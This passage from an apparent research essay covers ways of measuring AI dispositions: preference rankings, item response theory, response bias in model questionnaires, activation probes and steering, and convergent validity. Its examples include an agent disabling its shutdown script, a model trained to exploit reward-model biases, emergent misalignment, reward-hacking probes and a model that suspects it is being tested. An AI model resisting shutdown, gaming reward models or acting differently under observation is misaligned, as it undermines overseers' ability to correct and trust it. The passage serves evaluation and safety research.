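The test is less decisive against Mazeika and colleagues, who let the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while the parrot and a $10 note have averages of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. The model will pick the parrot over the $10 virtually every time, but the kayak over the $10 only 75 percent of the time. These choices break the rule even though they come from a single ranking. Unequal noise can't explain a full cycle like the one with the athlete, though, unless the cycle appeared by chance in the sample.

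Chawla and colleagues also fitted up to five rankings at once, each with its own weight, and tested how well they predicted the answers to pairs left out of the fitting. In most cases, several rankings predicted the answers at least as well as one. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the car dilemmas, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five. The comparison was with Bradley-Terry models, so it doesn't show that several rankings would beat a Thurstone model with unequal noise.

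A model can produce several rankings without having several sets of values. Denver came 41st in DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking of 50 cities by population but third, nearly level with New York, in two others, presumably because the model was confused about Denver. Chawla and colleagues say that they can't fully distinguish multiple rankings from errors that are correlated across comparisons, and that nobody has yet checked the rankings against the models' reasoning or internal activity.

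A developer should expect different behavior in a new situation depending on whether the agent has one ranking or several. The agent that disabled its shutdown script in 12 of 100 runs might have one ranking and make random errors. In that case, it prefers shutdown to tampering by about 2 units, and making tampering worse by another 2 units should reduce the rate to about 2 percent. But the agent might instead have two rankings, one that it follows in 88 percent of runs and another, followed in the rest, that puts staying on far above everything else. Making tampering a little worse would then hardly change the rate, and an average utility would hide the runs that the developer most needs to know about.

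## Estimating a trait from many test items

The overall rate at which the agent disabled its shutdown script depended on the mix of wordings in the test. School examiners have a similar problem, because a pupil who gets 60 percent on an easy exam may know less than one who gets 50 percent on a hard exam. One solution is to use the pattern of answers to many test items to infer a latent trait, which is a property that can't be observed directly.

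If a single trait causes the answers to a set of items, people with more of it should tend to answer all of them in the same direction. Once we know how much of the trait somebody has, knowing their answer to one item should not help us predict their answer to another. Statisticians call this local independence. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, traces the idea to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on intelligence.

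### Difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory turns this idea into formulas. A common one is the two-parameter logistic model:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the respondent's level of the trait, and $a$ and $b$ describe the item. Suppose the trait is resistance to shutdown, and "yes" means the agent disables the script. The difficulty $b$ is the level of resistance at which an agent has a 50% chance of disabling the script. Adding a notice that forbids editing the script would probably raise the difficulty. The discrimination $a$ is how sharply the probability rises around $b$. The
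 higher it is, the better the item separates agents just above that level from agents just below it.

| Item | Agent with trait 0 | Agent with trait 1 | Agent with trait 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 0, discrimination 1 | 50 percent | 73 percent | 95 percent |
| Difficulty 2, discrimination 1 | 12 percent | 27 percent | 73 percent |
| Difficulty 2, discrimination 3 | Under 1 percent | 5 percent | 95 percent |

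An agent that disables the script 12 percent of the time might have a trait of 0 and face an item of difficulty 2, or have a trait of 1 and face an item of difficulty 3. An evaluator can't tell which from that rate alone. But if many models take many items, a computer can search for the traits, difficulties and discriminations that make all the answers most probable. The evaluator can then compare two models that took different items, or predict what a model will do on an item it has never seen, provided that other models have taken that item.

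Fitting a latent trait model produces a value of $\theta$ whether or not the trait exists. Borsboom and colleagues point out that such a model fits whenever the answers have the right pattern, whatever produced that pattern. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a stricter requirement from the theory of testing, which is that the attribute must exist in the test taker and changes in it must cause changes in the score. A language model's score may instead reflect a tendency to say yes, or to pick high numbers, regardless of what the item says.

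### Separating the trait from the bias

Lin cites a finding that models may agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". People do this too, to a lesser extent, so psychologists often mix two kinds of item. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item, such as "I worry about things" in a test of neuroticism, indicates more of the trait, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I keep my cool", indicates less.

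Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, show why the mixture works. They model the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + \beta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the answer scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $\beta_i$ is the response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The keying $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Over many items, the noise averages out. The average answers to the forward items ($F$) and the reverse items ($R$) are then

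$$F = \theta + \beta, \qquad R = 2m - \theta + \beta$$

More of the trait raises $F$ and lowers $R$, while more bias raises both. Subtracting one average from the other therefore removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

$$\theta = m + \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad \beta = \frac{F + R}{2} - m$$

Suppose a model answers a neuroticism questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3. It averages 4.0 on the forward items and 3.6 on the reverse items. Its trait score is 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2, and its bias is 7.6/2 − 3 = +0.8. The model is close to the middle on neuroticism and tends to agree with statements regardless of their content. The choice of items could therefore make the same model look anxious or calm, with a score of 4.0 on the forward items alone or 2.4 on the reverse items alone. The reverse score is 2.4 because psychologists subtract answers to reverse items from 6.

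The same design works for choices. Researchers can label the risky option B in some problems of a gambling task and A in others, just as they ask a preference question in both orders.

### What makes models differ from one another

Meyer and colleagues applied this to 56 language models, 46 of which anyone can download. They used 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures one trait. Five came from a 300-item personality questionnaire, and the other 24 were questionnaires and gambling tasks about risk. They gave each model each item in a new conversation, then compared the results with existing personality data from 20,993 people and risk data from 1,507.

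If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high forward average will have a low reverse average, so the two will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation will be positive. On all five personality traits, the correlation was negative among people and positive among models. For neuroticism, it was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models.

The correlation also shows how much of the variation comes from bias. Leaving out the noise and writing $\sigma^2$ for a variance,

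$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_\beta^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\sigma_\beta^2}{\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\theta^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

For neuroticism, bias accounts for (1 + 0.68)/2, or 84 percent, of the variation between models, and for 9 percent of the variation between people. Across the five personality traits, the share ranges from 81 to 90 percent for models and from 9 to 16 percent for people.

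Meyer and colleagues checked several other explanations. Five of the models gave the same number to all 300 items, but the correlations stayed positive when these models were excluded. Reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", which language models can misread, but the result hardly changed when the only reverse-keyed items used were those without one. The bias also doesn't look like a trained habit of agreeing with people, because some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others the low end.

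More capable models showed less bias, but the trend was weak. Among the downloadable models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, correlations between the number of parameters and the size of the bias ranged from only −0.14 to −0.25, and none was statistically significant. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, had about half the average bias of the downloadable ones, but still more than twice that of the average person. The tests were run in April and May 2026, and the more capable models released since then may be less biased.

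The figure of 81 to 90 percent describes the differences between models, not the answers of any one model. If every model had the same aversion to shutdown, bias would account for all of the differences, even though the aversion would be real and very important. The models in this study did have similar estimated traits, but these were near the midpoint of the scale, so there is no sign of a strong shared disposition.

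Some items also make little sense for a language model, such as "I like to go to parties". A model that truthfully rejected both this and "I prefer to stay at home" would seem to have a bias towards "no", because the formula counts it as bias when an answer doesn't reverse for an item with the opposite meaning. Meyer and colleagues accept that questionnaires written for people may not be valid for models, and they warn against concluding that models have no dispositions.

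In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) did find stable differences between models' word ratings after removing this kind of bias. They had ten downloadable models rate more than 100,000 words five times each on 14 scales, such as how exciting, moral or masculine a word seems. They split the variation in ratings into patterns shared by all the models, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's consistent departures from the others on particular words, and noise. These departures accounted for 16.9 percent of the variation on average, from 4.8 percent for how pleasant a word is to 34 percent for its association with gender.

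These views were also related across scales. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other 13 scales than from other models' unusual ratings, by a factor of 1.7 to 3.4. So models differ in ways that a response bias can't explain. But Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences predict any other behavior, and rating a word as unusually exciting is weak evidence about whether a model would resist shutdown.

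### How a bias can look like a reliable trait

Psychologists often judge a test by whether its items agree with each other. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which for $k$ items with an average correlation of $\bar{r}$ is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k - 1)\bar{r}}$$

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.61 give an alpha of 0.94, which most psychologists would consider excellent.

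Suppose three models all have a trait of exactly 3, with biases of −1, 0 and +1, and answer without noise. On a questionnaire with only forward items, they answer 2, 3 and 4 respectively to every item. The models seem to have low, middling and high levels of the trait. The items agree perfectly and alpha is 1, but all of that agreement comes from the bias. Now suppose half the items are reverse-keyed. After the psychologist flips those answers, the model with the bias of +1 scores 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reverse items. Its average is 3, the same as the other two models, so the apparent differences disappear.

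The real models behaved much like this. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61, and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments the average correlation fell to about zero, and on one gambling task alpha was −0.52. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and the agreement between items was −0.95. For people it was only −0.41, and their answers still agreed across items on balanced instruments. Meyer and colleagues got similar results for the models when they changed the order of the options, showed the models their earlier answers, or used the models' internal probabilities instead of their written answers.

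A high alpha on a one-sided questionnaire is therefore almost no evidence that a language model has the trait in the questionnaire's name. Similarly, if the cautious choice on a safety test is always option A, or "yes" is always the dangerous answer, a model's consistency might come entirely from the format. An evaluator can guard against this by writing items on which the dangerous disposition and the likely biases would lead to opposite answers.

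### Propensities that can be too strong or too weak

Difficulty and discrimination work for measuring abilities, because having more of an ability never makes someone worse at a test. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that propensities are different, since a system can have too much or too little of one. They imagine offering a system a choice between a certain $10, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A very cautious system takes the $10, and a reckless one tries for the $500.

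They therefore give each item an ideal band, from a lower limit $l$ to an upper limit $u$, and multiply two logistic curves:

$$P(\text{best option}) = A \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - l)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(u - \theta)}}$$

The left-hand curve rises as the propensity $\theta$ passes the lower limit, and the right-hand curve falls as it passes the upper limit, so their product is high only in the band between the limits. The constant $A$ makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The curves are steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability near one half at the limits. Without an upper limit, the formula reduces to the two-parameter logistic model.

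Their illustration puts the band for the gamble between −3 and 1, on a scale where positive numbers mean caution. With a basic steepness of 1, a system at −1 always picks the best option, a system at 1 picks it about 54 percent of the time, and a system at 3 about 4 percent of the time. Other items have narrower bands. A system choosing between $100 in a red pot and $101 in a blue one will wrongly pick red if it has even a slight preference for that color. If the blue pot held $200, the system would pick blue despite a much stronger preference for red.

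In ordinary item response theory, an item's difficulty comes from how a population of test takers did on it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wanted scores that don't depend on which other systems exist, so they had a language model, GPT-4.1, set the bands using a rubric that describes seven levels of each propensity, from −3 to +3. For each item, GPT-4.1 identified the unbiased option, then worked outwards from zero, judging at each level whether a system with that much bias would still choose that option more often than not. The band ends at the last level on each side where GPT-4.1 judged that it would. This makes new items easy to add, but any mistake GPT-4.1 makes about an item becomes an error in the scale.

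The researchers wrote about 350 multiple-choice items for each of four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about). They kept the items easy so that wrong answers would reflect a propensity and not a lack of ability. Twelve models took the tests with no special instructions, and again under seven prompts that told them how strongly to show the propensity. For most combinations of model and propensity, the measured level had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the prompted level.

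There were some odd exceptions. When the researchers told a small reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen family to have a strong preference for risk, it scored +3.64, which is more cautious than the top level of the rubric. A small Llama model from Meta scored −2.79, which is very reckless, with no prompt, but +1.33 when they told it to have no preference.

### What the prompts limit

A model can follow a prompt without having the disposition the prompt describes. The prompt for a strong aversion to risk told the model to choose the safer option unless the risky one was worth more than twice as much on average, with an exception for guaranteed losses. A model that chooses safe options under this prompt has shown that it can follow a rule. Lin raises this problem for research on language models generally, warning that a prompt that specifies the task too strongly may measure instruction-following.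 Similarly, a doctor could check that a new gait test detects a limp by asking an actor to limp. This would be a sensible check, but it would not show that the test can detect a limp in someone who was not told to limp.

The results for risk aversion suggest that this matters. When the models were prompted to avoid risk unconditionally, the formula fitted all twelve well, scoring between 0.81 and 0.86 on a measure where 1 is a perfect fit. With no prompt, it scored 0.12 or less for eleven of the twelve. This is partly because every band is built outwards from zero, so a nearly neutral model should get almost every item right, leaving little for its propensity to explain. Even so, the method has worked best on models that researchers had told to be extreme, while an evaluator looking for a dangerous disposition wants to know about models that nobody has told to have one.

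Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether propensities help to predict performance elsewhere. They used 360 questions, each paired with a passage of text, and half of the questions could not be answered from the passage. A model inclined to speak beyond its knowledge (ultracrepidarianism) should do badly on those. They trained a statistical predictor to guess whether a given model would answer each question correctly, using 18 ratings of the abilities the question required. Adding the question's band for ultracrepidarianism raised the predictor's score from 0.676 to 0.694 on average. The score is the chance that the predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so 0.5 is guessing.

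They then used six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service entrance exams, none designed around a propensity. When they trained the predictor on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth, adding the bands improved accuracy by 0.019 on average, with gains for ten of the twelve models. When the training data included questions from all six benchmarks, the improvement was 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

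The bands helped most on unfamiliar benchmarks, where prediction is hardest, which is encouraging. But the gains are small, and they don't show that a propensity measured on one test predicts behaviour on another. The predictor used the questions' bands and learned from each model's record of right and wrong answers, but it never used the propensity score the model had received on the original 350 items. A more direct test would put that score and each new question's band into the formula and check whether the resulting probabilities were accurate.

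### Whether one model has the trait

Even with no response bias, it would be unclear what $\theta$ describes. Borsboom and colleagues imagine John, whose level of intelligence goes with a 70 percent chance of answering "2 + 2 = …" correctly. This could mean that John himself would get it right 70 percent of the time, or that 70 percent of people at his level always get it right and the other 30 percent never do. A single round of testing can't distinguish these. A tester would have to ask John the same question many times and brainwash him between attempts so that he didn't remember it.

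With a language model this is easy, because the tester can start a fresh conversation. The agent that disabled its script in 12 of 100 runs was a single agent, so the 12 percent can't come from a mixture of agents that always do it and agents that never do. Meyer and colleagues, however, turned off the randomness in the models' answers, so their results concern only the differences between models.

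Repeating one item still doesn't show that a single trait lies behind one model's answers to different items. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, argues that a position on a latent trait only places someone relative to a population. If John has an IQ of 115, he is one standard deviation above the average, and nobody could confirm that by examining his brain. His IQ would also fall if everybody else became cleverer. Likewise, if developers released a hundred very compliant models, an older model could move up a scale of resistance to shutdown without behaving any differently. To set a limit on such a scale, a regulator would have to tie it to a fixed set of models or, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues try to do, to the content of the items.

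Borsboom was replying to Weinberger, who holds that if a latent trait is a cause, changing it in an individual must change that individual's scores. Borsboom thinks the argument has a gap, because changing everyone else can also change a person's position. But he finds a purely relative reading unsatisfying, since it makes little sense of research into, for example, the neural basis of personality.

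It is also unclear what counts as one individual. A model's weights stay the same when a user gives it a different character to play, but its propensities may change. Under different prompts, GPT-4o's measured risk aversion ranged from −2.16 to 2.37, a wider range than the twelve models covered without those prompts, if the small Llama model is excluded. The trait may therefore belong to the combination of a model and its instructions.

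To predict what one agent will do next, a developer needs a trait that operates inside that agent, and a ranking of many models can't establish that such a trait exists. Better evidence would come from changing the agent, by further training or by altering its internal activity, and finding that its answers to all the items shifted by the amounts implied by each item's difficulty and discrimination.

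## Looking for goals inside the network

In a gas, temperature is proportional to the average energy of the molecules' motion:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, m\, \overline{v^2} = \tfrac{3}{2}\, k\, T$$

Here $m$ is the mass of a molecule, $\overline{v^2}$ the average of its squared speed, $k$ a constant and $T$ the temperature above absolute zero. Physicists established this relation only after they had good thermometers, and it explained why some thermometers were better than others. Molecules in thin air hardly affect one another, so the air's pressure depends almost entirely on how many there are and how energetically they move. That is why Regnault's two air thermometers agreed even though one held much denser air.

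Some researchers hope to explain a model's goals in a similar way, by finding the internal state that produces the behaviour. An evaluator could then identify the goal before the model acted on it. In a 2021 paper quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Elhage and colleagues thought that reverse-engineering language models might also help people anticipate safety problems in models not yet built.

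### Reading a direction and pushing on it

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations. Researchers collect activations from examples they have labelled, then train a probe, which is a simple classifier that guesses the label from the activations. One of the simplest probes uses the difference between two averages:

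$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{yes}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no}}$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{yes}}$ is the average activation in examples with the property and $\bar{h}_{\text{no}}$ the average in examples without it.

Suppose a developer wants a probe for the agent that disabled its shutdown script in 12 of 100 runs, and each list of activations has only two numbers. The activations average (5, 2) just before the agent disables the script and (1, 2) at the same stage of the other runs. The difference is (4, 0), so the probe uses only the first number, and its threshold is the halfway point, 3. If the activations in a new run are (4, 7), the probe predicts tampering because 4 is above 3.

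A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the agent uses it. Any model that reads a notice about a shutdown at noon will represent the shutdown somehow, whether or not it tends to resist. To find out whether the information is used, researchers change the activations and let the model continue:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

This is called steering, and $\alpha$ sets its direction and strength. Suppose a negative $\alpha$ stops the tampering and a positive $\alpha$ increases it, while equally large changes in random directions do neither. Then something along $v$ affects the behaviour.

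*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts a test like this that Anthropic ran on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never misbehaved in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in more than 80 it said it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers then steered it away from directions that they thought represented this suspicion. The model voiced the suspicion less often, and it misbehaved in 0 to 5 percent of scenarios under most settings and in up to 8 or 9 percent with some directions. Steering with random directions had neither effect. The researchers concluded that recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles, not that the model had been scheming. The results are good evidence that these directions affect behaviour, but they don't establish why.

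### An agent in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combined probes with tests of behaviour. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in grids between 7 and 15 squares wide. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a grid contained a key but no door to unlock, the model picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

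They next trained probes to predict what was in each square of the grid from the model's activations alone. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, was right about 39 percent of the time. A small neural network was right about 70 percent of the time, which suggests that the model does not encode the map linearly. The decoded map was blurry, but the positions it showed as most likely for the agent and the goal were, on average, less than two squares from the true ones.

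The map helps to distinguish poor ability from weak pursuit of the goal. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right according to the decoded map, so the model may have been heading for where it represented the goal to be. However, more of the model's moves overall were right in the real grid (about 87 percent) than according to the decoded map (82.5 percent), so the map does not fully explain what guided the model. The researchers could raise the map's figure above the real grid's by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but that also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

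The interventions were less successful. The researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the move. Changing a single layer had no effect, even at the kind of position where the probes had found the map. Replacing every layer's activations for the description of the grid is also much like showing the model another grid.

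Even a perfect map would show only where the model represents the goal square. That wouldn't establish that the model is trying to reach it, since a spectator could represent the square just as well without wanting to go there.

### The value axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that tracks how well its current attempt is going, which is closer to wanting. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a secret rule, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt earned +1 or −1. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, the first paragraph written after the player worked out the rule. They then averaged the model's activations on the words after the dash and subtracted the average for the words before it.

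Words after a dash also come later in the paragraph, so this direction might have reflected only position. Results on other tasks make that unlikely. On competition maths problems, the reading dropped just before the model corrected itself with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually". Steering the model along the direction made these corrections rarer, and steering it the opposite way made them more common.

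Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 versions of the model, each to prefer a particular word, such as "accordion", when choosing from a short list. Training changed the models' choices far more than it changed the reading.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the preferred word | 27 percent | 88 percent |
| Axis most active on that word in the model's own answer | 21 percent | 36.2 percent |
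| Axis most active on that word in the user's list (ten models) | 19.3 percent | 20.2 percent |

The reading moved in the right direction in 44 of the 50 models, so it responds to a preference that training has instilled. But using it to guess a model's preferred word from one trial would give the wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time. Steering the word up the axis where it appeared in the user's list did not make the model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis tracks the model's confidence in its own course of action, not how desirable an option is.

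Jiang and colleagues also built a second direction from the same conversations, by comparing the paragraph in which the player discovered the rule with the one after it. Steering an option up this second axis did make the model choose it more often, raising the rate from 37.7 to 44.1 percent. Either direction could reasonably have been called "value", and only experiments showed that the two behave differently. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that there are many reasonable ways to construct such an axis, because a model's belief about value is "not precisely defined", a difficulty De Luc also had with his three liquids.

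One result does suggest that the axis reflects something the model uses in more than one task. Jiang and colleagues gave 20 of the trained models a programming problem and asked them to name their variables after the preferred word. The models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, although nobody had trained them to link that word with terse code. Steering up the axis had the same effect, but naming variables after other words did not.

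### Traits that move together

If one internal variable influences many kinds of behaviour, measuring it could help to predict behaviour that nobody has tested. Persona vectors are an attempt to find such variables for character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, researchers can extract a persona vector automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. They average the model's activations on text that shows the trait and subtract the average on text that doesn't. A developer can then monitor the trait by measuring activations along the vector while the model runs, or suppress it by steering activations in the opposite direction. Another group extracted ten vectors, one for each end of five standard personality traits, and found that adding vectors combined the traits.

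Steering a model along a vector for a trait could provide the evidence that questionnaires lack. If steering along a vector for neuroticism made a model agree more with "I worry about things" and less with "I keep my cool", a bias towards agreeing could not explain the change. However, a vector extracted while a model acts out a description may capture the acting rather than a disposition the model has when it isn't asked to act.

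In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code. It did not do this when the training examples contained the same flawed code but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the change, which seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the character of whoever was writing the code.

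A shared internal variable would explain this. Training that shifted the variable to produce bad code would also have shifted everything else that depends on it. To confirm this, researchers have to find an internal direction along which the model shifted during training, reverse that shift, and check that the code and the other answers improve together. Even then, the variable would only roughly predict the model's behavior, since the model answered most of the unrelated questions normally.

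### Models with a planted objective

To check a method for detecting goals, researchers can deliberately give a model a hidden objective, so that they know what an auditor ought to find. This is the nearest equivalent to the freezing and boiling water that early thermometer makers could use to check their instruments.

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective. They taught it that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, have certain odd biases, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited biases that the training had never rewarded it for exploiting, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models and not just a list of habits. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three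 found it. The fourth could only send the model messages and had no access to its internals or training data.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used the same misaligned model (one whose aims conflict with its developer's intentions) to test a tool that translates activations into text. In this tool, one language model writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so nobody has to label examples with the right answer. AI agents equipped with the tool found the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with other methods, and could succeed without seeing the training data.

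The descriptions sometimes mention details that don't appear in the text the model was reading, although the general theme is usually right. To check whether a description captured something the model used, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a point where Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, turned the edited text back into an activation and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

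The tool also starts from summaries written by another language model, so its descriptions use everyday words. If a description contains "the model wants to stay on", someone still has to work out which sense of "wants" the activation supports.

Success in finding a planted objective is encouraging but hard to generalise from, because the objective belongs to one model with one training history. An objective that a model picked up by accident might leave fainter traces. Researchers also have to confirm that the planting worked, which Marks and colleagues did by looking at the model's behaviour.

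### What the search takes for granted

Most probes need labelled examples, and labelling examples of a goal requires a definition of that goal. To build a probe for "wanting to avoid shutdown", a developer could label runs by whether the agent disabled the shutdown script, or by whether the model says it minds being shut down. The first probe would detect upcoming tampering and the second upcoming complaints, but neither could show which label correctly defines the goal. This matters less for behaviour that people can identify independently. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), for example, describes probes that detect when a model is gaming its score, which an investigator can often confirm by looking at what the model did.

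Subtracting averages can also hide a goal. If the agent had the goal of avoiding shutdown in all 100 runs but acted on it in only 12, the goal would be equally active in both groups and would cancel out. The remaining direction would represent whatever made the agent act in those 12 runs. To find the goal, the developer would need to compare the agent with one that lacked it, and would already have to know which agent lacked it.

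A goal may not be stored in one place either. It could depend on activity spread over many layers and tokens, as the map in the grid seems to have done. A direction that works in one setting can also fail in another. Henry notes that in 2021 researchers found a neuron in BERT, an older language model, that seemed to encode a single concept, but the pattern did not hold on a different set of texts. He also cites a study in which researchers with access to a probe or control over the model's training could stop the probe from detecting anything.

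A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that looking inside models can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." The search may have targeted the wrong thing, or there may have been no goal to find.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain the internal workings of models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported that over the past year the team had turned towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to read. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Nanda,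 Engels and colleagues had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is hopeful about complete explanations and argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If that is right, it removes one obstacle, but a list of what each neuron responds to would not by itself measure goals. Researchers would still need to work out how to infer goals from the list, just as someone who knew the speed of every molecule in a room could calculate the temperature only because physicists had already worked out which average to take.

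## Checking whether different measures of one disposition agree

A developer who wants to know how strongly an agent resists shutdown can count how often it disables a shutdown script, fit utilities to its choices, give it a questionnaire or train a probe on its activations. If the numbers describe the agent, they should agree.

Regnault compared thermometers of the same type. Temperature measurement later passed a harder test, because thermometers based on unrelated principles, such as gas pressure and the electrical resistance of a platinum wire, agree closely after calibration. Psychologists call agreement between different methods convergent validity.

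A thermometer also has to be unaffected by anything other than temperature. The earliest air thermometers were open to the atmosphere, so they also responded to air pressure. Two of them side by side could have shown the same change in temperature when only the air pressure had changed. Sealing the tube solved the problem. Psychologists say that a measure has discriminant validity if it separates the property it is named after from other properties.

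### Campbell and Fiske's table

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both kinds of validity at once. Researchers measure at least two traits with at least two methods, then put the correlation between each pair of scores in a multitrait-multimethod table.

Suppose researchers measure resistance to shutdown and long-windedness in many models, using a questionnaire and a set of staged tasks. Each score is

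$$x = aT + bM + \varepsilon$$

where $T$ is the trait, $M$ is whatever the method adds to all its scores (such as a tendency to agree with every statement) and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If $T$, $M$ and $x$ all have a variance of 1, and the traits and method effects are unrelated, the correlations are easy to work out. Scores for one trait from two methods correlate at $a_1 a_2$, and scores for two traits from one method correlate at $b^2$. Let $a$ be 0.5 and $b$ be 0.8 for the questionnaire, and let $a$ be 0.8 and $b$ be 0.4 for the tasks.

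| | Resistance, questionnaire | Long-windedness, questionnaire | Resistance, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-windedness, questionnaire | 0.64 | | |
| Resistance, tasks | 0.40 | 0 | |
| Long-windedness, tasks | 0 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Campbell and Fiske wanted the correlations between two measures of the same trait to be clearly above zero and to exceed those between different traits measured by different methods. This table meets both conditions, since the former are 0.40 and the latter are zero. They also wanted the same-trait correlations to exceed those between different traits measured by the same method. The questionnaire fails this condition because models' answers about shutdown correlate more strongly with their answers about long-windedness (0.64) than with what they do when somebody tries to shut them down (0.40).

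Low correlations between scores for different traits are weak evidence by themselves that the measures work, because random scores would produce them too. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two programs that score text for psychological traits and found little correlation between their scores for different traits. But their scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06, which is also close to what random scores would produce.

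The methods also have to differ enough that they are unlikely to share a bias. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), an early application of the table to language models, tested convergent validity by comparing one personality questionnaire with another, and the same response bias could affect both.

Language models can do well on the full test when they are playing a character. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) checked six traits in models given personas, and 68 percent of the 360 comparisons met all three of Campbell and Fiske's conditions. Respectfulness always met them, while intellectual curiosity and creative imagination did worst. This shows that models can portray a character consistently across methods, but it leaves open whether they have consistent dispositions without an assigned character.

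### What models say about themselves

Questionnaires written for people may fail on models because the questions make little sense for them. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, avoided this problem by writing 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five groups, which Contreras treated as traits. Answers to the items within each trait were very consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93.

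Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary requests. A panel of three AI judges rated every reply for the same five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapting to the user) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholding its own judgment) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (caution and refusal) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
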